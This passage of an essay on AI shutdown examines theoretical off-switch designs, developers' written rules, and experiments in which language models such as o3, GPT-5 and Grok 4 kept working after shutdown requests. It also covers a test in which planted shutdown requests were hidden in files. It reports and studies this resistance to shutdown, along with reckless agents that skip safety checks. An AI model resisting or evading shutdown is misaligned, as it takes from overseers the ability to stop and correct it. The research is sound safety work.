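He compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail for not paying taxes, they would rather have kept the money. That person ignores that paying makes jail less likely, just as the neutral agent ignores that pressing the button makes a longer and more productive run more likely.

The same habit can make an agent reckless. Suppose skipping a safety check lets it move one more folder however long it runs, but raises the chance that the operator stops it early from 1% to 99%. It would move 9.94 folders on average with the check and 5.06 without it. The neutral agent still skips the check, because doing so lets it move 5 folders rather than 4 if it is stopped early, and 11 rather than 10 if it isn't.

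Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness, which they think the expected number of coins captures better. Thorstad reads this as a compromise that trades some competence for an agent that accepts shutdown. A defender of the design could add that the reckless agent at least lets the operator stop it, so its designers can retrain it to value the check.

The loss in performance also depends on what counts as shutdown. If shutdown means any end to the agent's activity, the records agent won't make even a small effort to renew a server session that expires at midnight. If it means only the operator's signal, the agent can renew the session and avoid crashes. It then loses performance only where doing well would require influencing whether the operator sends the signal. That loss seems small in most jobs, since an operator who wants a longer run can leave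 the agent on.

Thorstad's broader complaint is that designers are giving up performance for protection they may not need. If systems that care about people would stop after a clear warning anyway, a design doesn't need to ignore the value of a longer run. That is a fair reason to measure how often systems resist shutdown before choosing a design. But ignoring that value protects against errors that designers haven't found, and a low rate of resistance in familiar tests is only weak evidence about those errors.

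### What developers tell their models

Companies that build language models have also put the decision into written rules. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, does not allow Claude to resist shutdown on its own judgement. Claude may disagree, object openly and decline to help with work it considers wrong, but it may not use deception, sabotage or escape to avoid being shut down or retrained.

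In its constitution, Anthropic asks that this priority not depend on Claude's other values or on how uncertain Claude is about its own judgement. In the off-switch game, by contrast, the AI's only reason to defer is its uncertainty. Anthropic explains that training is imperfect, so a model could end up with mistaken values, and that people can't yet verify whether a model's judgement can be trusted to decide when to resist. The company accepts that the rule could prevent Claude from resisting when resisting would be right.

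OpenAI's Model Spec, in its versions from late 2025, prohibits models from pursuing goals of their own beyond those given by their instructions and the document itself. It lists self-preservation and evading shutdown among the forbidden goals, and misaligned goals among the risks it is meant to address. The ban applies to goals pursued as ends in themselves, so it fits less well when a model avoids shutdown only to finish its task. Another rule helps with that case by requiring a time limit on long-running autonomous work, after which the agent and any agents under it must stop unless someone renews the permission.

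Both documents put acceptance of shutdown outside the model's own weighing of costs and benefits, much as a lexicographic ranking does. They don't prove that a model will comply, because the model has to learn the rule in training and then recognise when it applies. Carey's hard-coded shutdown module doesn't depend on the model learning or recognising a rule, provided the agent can't get around the module.

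### What each design depends on

| Design | What it must get right | How failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| Inference alone | The human's preferences, how the human chooses, and what the human knows | The agent ignores a request and gives a confident reason |
| Obedience, vigilance and caution as requirements | What is good for the human, and whether the human knows enough to decide | Operators learn of faults too late, or find that stopping has become too harmful |
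| Utility indifference | The size of the payment, and the agent's ability to stop everything it has started | Helper programs keep running after shutdown, or the agent presses its own button |
| Causal indifference | Keeping the human informed by some other means | The agent obeys every request, but its reports get worse and harmful jobs go unstopped |
| Shutdown ranked strictly first | What counts as a request and as shutdown | The agent obeys fake requests, or neglects its work to guard against tiny risks to the switch |
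| Five weighted scores | The gaps between the weights, the trained scores, and a vigilant human | The agent acts without waiting in an unfamiliar situation, or waits for an operator who approves everything |
| No preference between runs of different length | Training that carries over to real work, and a cost to every way of resisting | The agent makes an effort to avoid or bring about shutdown, or takes risks that get it stopped |
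| Written rules | Training that makes the model follow the rule under pressure | The model repeats the rule when asked but breaks it to finish a task |

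## How language models respond to shutdown instructions

The records agent has a list of possible preferences, a probability for each and a formula for updating them. Developers build language models differently, by training a network to predict text and then adjusting it until its answers earn good ratings and its work passes tests. If such a model stops when someone asks it to, it may have inferred that something is wrong, or it may just have learned to follow such instructions. The theory of uncertain preferences applies to it only by analogy, and experiments are needed to show how good the analogy is.

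Language models can do parts of the inference. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compares models' belief updates in games with hidden information against Bayes' rule. The updates were roughly Bayesian at first but became less so as the interaction went on. In *BayesBench* (2026), models inferred a user's type from a history of ratings but didn't reliably use it to predict the user's other ratings. *CUPID* (2025) tested whether models could use earlier sessions to identify the preference relevant to a new request. None scored above 60% on a measure that penalises both missed and invented preferences, although those models are now old. A language model moving the company's records might therefore infer that its operator rarely stops a job without cause, but not use this when she asks it to stop.

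### Thirteen models and a list of maths problems

The best-known test of shutdown comes from Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a US organisation. By Thorstad's account, they gave thirteen models a list of maths problems to solve one at a time. Partway through, each model received a message that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

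The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs when they had no instruction to accept it. When the user's message told them to comply, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when the instruction made clear that shutdown came first even if it interfered with the task. Its rate fell to 2% only when the instruction gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

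The first result is less alarming than it looks, because the user had asked for answers and the shutdown message gave no reason for stopping. If such a message is equally likely whether or not the work is harmful, its likelihood ratio is 1, and even an ideal preference learner would have no reason to stop. This explanation doesn't apply to Grok 4's 72%, because by then the user had said what they wanted.

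According to a one-week replication project published by BlueDot, models in the original study also resisted shutdown more when the instruction to comply was in the system prompt, the standing text that comes before a user's messages, than when it was in the user's message. It is hard to see why a model estimating people's wishes would treat the two so differently.

### Guessing what the user meant

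In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda argue that the models resisted because their instructions conflicted. They built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each condition. They counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately asked for the next problem and so let the shutdown happen, which was a stricter measure than Palisade's.

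| What the user told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and the model must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions, and the model should keep asking for problems | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Nothing about shutdown in advance, and the request comes only after the task is finished | 100% |

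OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also never tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs with each of the two clarified wordings, and they complied every time when the request came after the task. When the BlueDot project repeated part of this with o4-mini, the model resisted shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's wording and in none with the clarified wording.

Of everything in these experiments, Gemini's written reasoning comes closest to treating shutdown as a question about what people want. When the user told Gemini to allow shutdown and it didn't, it wrote that it had to finish the task or at least keep its progress. In 89% of those cases, it also wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the real challenge. One of the researchers compares this to an escape room in which a voice announces that taking the key will end the game early. A player might well assume that the announcement is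 part of the puzzle.

So the model's reasoning addressed what the user meant but reached the wrong conclusion, which is a bad sign for relying on models to infer whether to accept shutdown. In the discussion under the Google DeepMind post, two participants with different views of the result agreed that telling the model to obey the user's intent probably wouldn't have been enough. One explained that the intent was unclear to the model. Neth's point about priors also applies, because a model whose prior favors trick questions will interpret a plain request as one.

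The clarified wording settled which instruction took priority and told the model to keep requesting problems. The researchers added the second part because Gemini sometimes did nothing, treating inaction as the way to accept shutdown. Some of the apparent resistance was therefore a failed attempt to comply. A model with no observed failures may also still fail on rare occasions. By the rule of three, no failures in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, and no failures in BlueDot's 100 runs with a rate of up to about 3%.

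Palisade's researchers accept much of this. They attribute the resistance largely to something like a drive to complete tasks, and say they never claimed that it came from a will to survive. But they disagree that clear wording always removes it. In Futurism's *Go Out Swinging*, they report that stricter instructions often fail to do so, and add that models in real use will often face conflicting instructions. The Google DeepMind team tried Palisade's clarified wording in its own environment and found it less effective than the team's own wording, which suggests that exact phrasing explains at least part of the disagreement. In February 2026, Palisade Research reported a test with a robot controlled by a language model. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown again reduced resistance, but did not eliminate it in simulated trials.

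It is less clear whether the prospect of permanent deletion matters. Palisade found more resistance when models were told they would never run again, according to TRT World's *Advanced AI models show “survival-like” behaviours, researchers warn*. Gemini complied every time under a similar threat, but only when its instructions already put shutdown first. A weak preference for staying on might show in a model's behaviour only when its instructions conflict.

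A critic in the same discussion objected that ambiguity was the wrong explanation. In the critic's view, the model had noticed that shutdown would stop it finishing its task, which is Omohundro's argument, and a clear instruction outweighed that reasoning without removing it. Another participant replied that the source of the goal matters. If the goal comes from the user's instructions, the user can add that shutdown takes priority, but that instruction may not override a goal the model acquired in training. The critic thought this difference mattered less, since a model given a new goal every session could still rediscover the same reason to stay on. The maths experiments can't settle this because the competing goal came from the user in all of them.

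### Thorstad's reasons for caution

Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations. He denies that the study by Schlatter and colleagues is much evidence that future systems would resist when their actions were about to cause a catastrophe, and gives four reasons:

1. Nothing in the maths task would have done any significant harm.
2. It was one study of one task.
3. Most of the trouble came from Grok 4, and the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.
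4. Clearer instructions removed the resistance in the Google DeepMind experiment.

The first reason is the strongest. A model that won't abandon an arithmetic task may still stop if someone warns it that people will die. Later tests have weakened the second reason. The third holds for models instructed to comply, but without that instruction, GPT-5 and o3 resisted about as often as Grok 4.

Thorstad also takes the fourth result as a sign that giving models a reason makes them more likely to comply. He counts the warning that the model would be wiped and replaced as an explanation of the request, and notes that resistance disappeared when models received it. But the researchers added that warning to make compliance harder, and the instructions had already produced full compliance without it, so the experiment can't show whether giving a reason makes compliance easier.

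### Models released in 2026

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer models in a much wider range of situations. The team includes Elliott Thornley, whose theorem Thorstad disputes. They took recordings of agents at work, cut each one off at some point, inserted a shutdown request and observed what the model did next. The recordings came from two sets of programming and command-line tasks (SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2) and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions. Using 150 tasks or sessions, six wordings of the request, ten positions for inserting it and seven models, they ran 63,000 tests.

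The model could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or ask for a check of the request's digital signature to confirm that it came from the trusted operator. Overall, models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each failed in no more than 0.3% of tests on any of the three, while Qwen 3.8 27B, whose weights anyone can download, failed in 11.7% of tests on Terminal-Bench.

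Biyani and colleagues also ran tests with no trusted operator and no signature check. In some, they sent the usual requests as plain text. In others, they hid a request in a file or a query result that the agent read as part of its task, where the right response was to ignore it. The results for Terminal-Bench were:

| Model | Failed to comply, signature check available | Failed to comply, no signature check | Stopped for a planted request |
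|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

A compliance rate alone is a poor measure of judgement. Without the signature check, Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely disobeyed a genuine request, but it also stopped for 81% of the planted ones, so anyone who could edit a file could probably have halted it. Fable 5 disobeyed genuine requests far more often but almost never stopped for a planted one. The signature check is probably only part of the reason most models complied more often in the main tests. Those models also received a list of ways to respond, including a command for stopping, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had similarly done better once it knew how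 to comply.

Doubt about the sender doesn't explain every failure either. On SWE-chat, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the check had confirmed the signature. Some of the SWE-chat failures may not have been resistance. In about 18% of those for which Biyani and colleagues have a stated reason, the model accepted the order and asked for no extra time, but chose "postpone" instead of "stop".

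Results for the six wordings hint that models consider what people want. In one wording, the model was told that the team that requested the task had cancelled it and wouldn't use the changes. This wording produced the fewest failures in all three sets of tests, as one would expect if models work because somebody wants the result. On SWE-chat, the failure rate was 0.3% with this wording and 2.7% with a plain request to stop.

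Other comparisons fit this explanation less well. A request that cited a human overseer but gave no reason did almost as well on SWE-chat, at 0.4%. A request that gave a good reason, an emergency elsewhere that needed the computing resources, did much worse, at 2.4%, and models that disobeyed it usually doubted that it was genuine. A warning that the agent had used 95% of its budget sometimes made a model hurry to finish, although the same message included an instruction to stop at once. Thorstad expects models to comply more readily when a request is clear and comes with good reasons, but a reason can also make a request seem less genuine.

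Biyani and colleagues used another AI model to sort the stated reasons for disobeying. It applied eight fixed questions, such as whether the agent thought the request was fake or its work was nearly finished. None of the questions covered whether the agent had considered what the user wanted or whether its work might be doing harm, so the results don't show whether the agents weighed either. The researchers also sorted only the responses that failed to comply, so the results don't show what reasons the models gave for stopping.

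Their method has other limits, most of which they point out. All the tasks involve software, and all the goals come from the instructions. The models' proposed commands never ran. An agent that talked its operator out of asking for shutdown would score as perfectly compliant. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test, although two other AI models identified the SWE-chat transcripts as tests no more readily than they did transcripts of real use.

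### An experiment that varies the user's record

No published experiment appears to have varied what a model can infer about a user's wishes before the user asks it to stop. Such an experiment would have to keep the task, the wording of the request and the sender's authority the same, and change only the history. The records agent shows what to look for:

| What the history shows | Probability of harm after a request | An agent that weighs the evidence | An agent that always obeys |
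|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of jobs are harmful, and the operator rarely stops harmless ones | 67% | Stops | Stops |
| 10% of jobs are harmful, and the operator stops half of the harmless ones | 17% | Continues | Stops |
| 1% of jobs are harmful, and the operator rarely stops harmless ones | 15% | Continues | Stops |

Existing tests can't distinguish the two kinds of agent because they contain nothing like the second and third rows. A company that wants a reliable off switch would prefer that the history make no difference, and developers ask for this in their written rules too. If a real model complied less often as the record of harmless jobs grew, it would show the flaw that makes the records agent refuse after 54 clean jobs.

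The experimenters would need to measure the model's beliefs as well as its actions. To avoid influencing the decision, they could ask separate copies of the model, before and after the request, how likely the job is to be harmful. If the estimate changes with the history but the decision doesn't, the model is probably following an instruction. If neither changes, it may not have understood the history. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) describes an experiment that could serve as a template, although it doesn't include a shutdown request. A simulated user with a fixed hidden preference repeatedly chooses among three options, and the paper compares language models with an ideal Bayesian assistant that updates its beliefs after every choice.

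Researchers should take a second measurement before the shutdown request, while the model can still affect whether the user can interrupt it, as the robot can in the off-switch game.

A long record of clean jobs makes a long transcript, and models get worse at updating their beliefs over long interactions, so the experiment needs a comparison group with an equally long but uninformative history. It also needs many runs, because the best models now rarely fail. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in failures from 1% to 2%, at the usual 5% significance level, the experimenters would need about 2,300 independent runs for each history.
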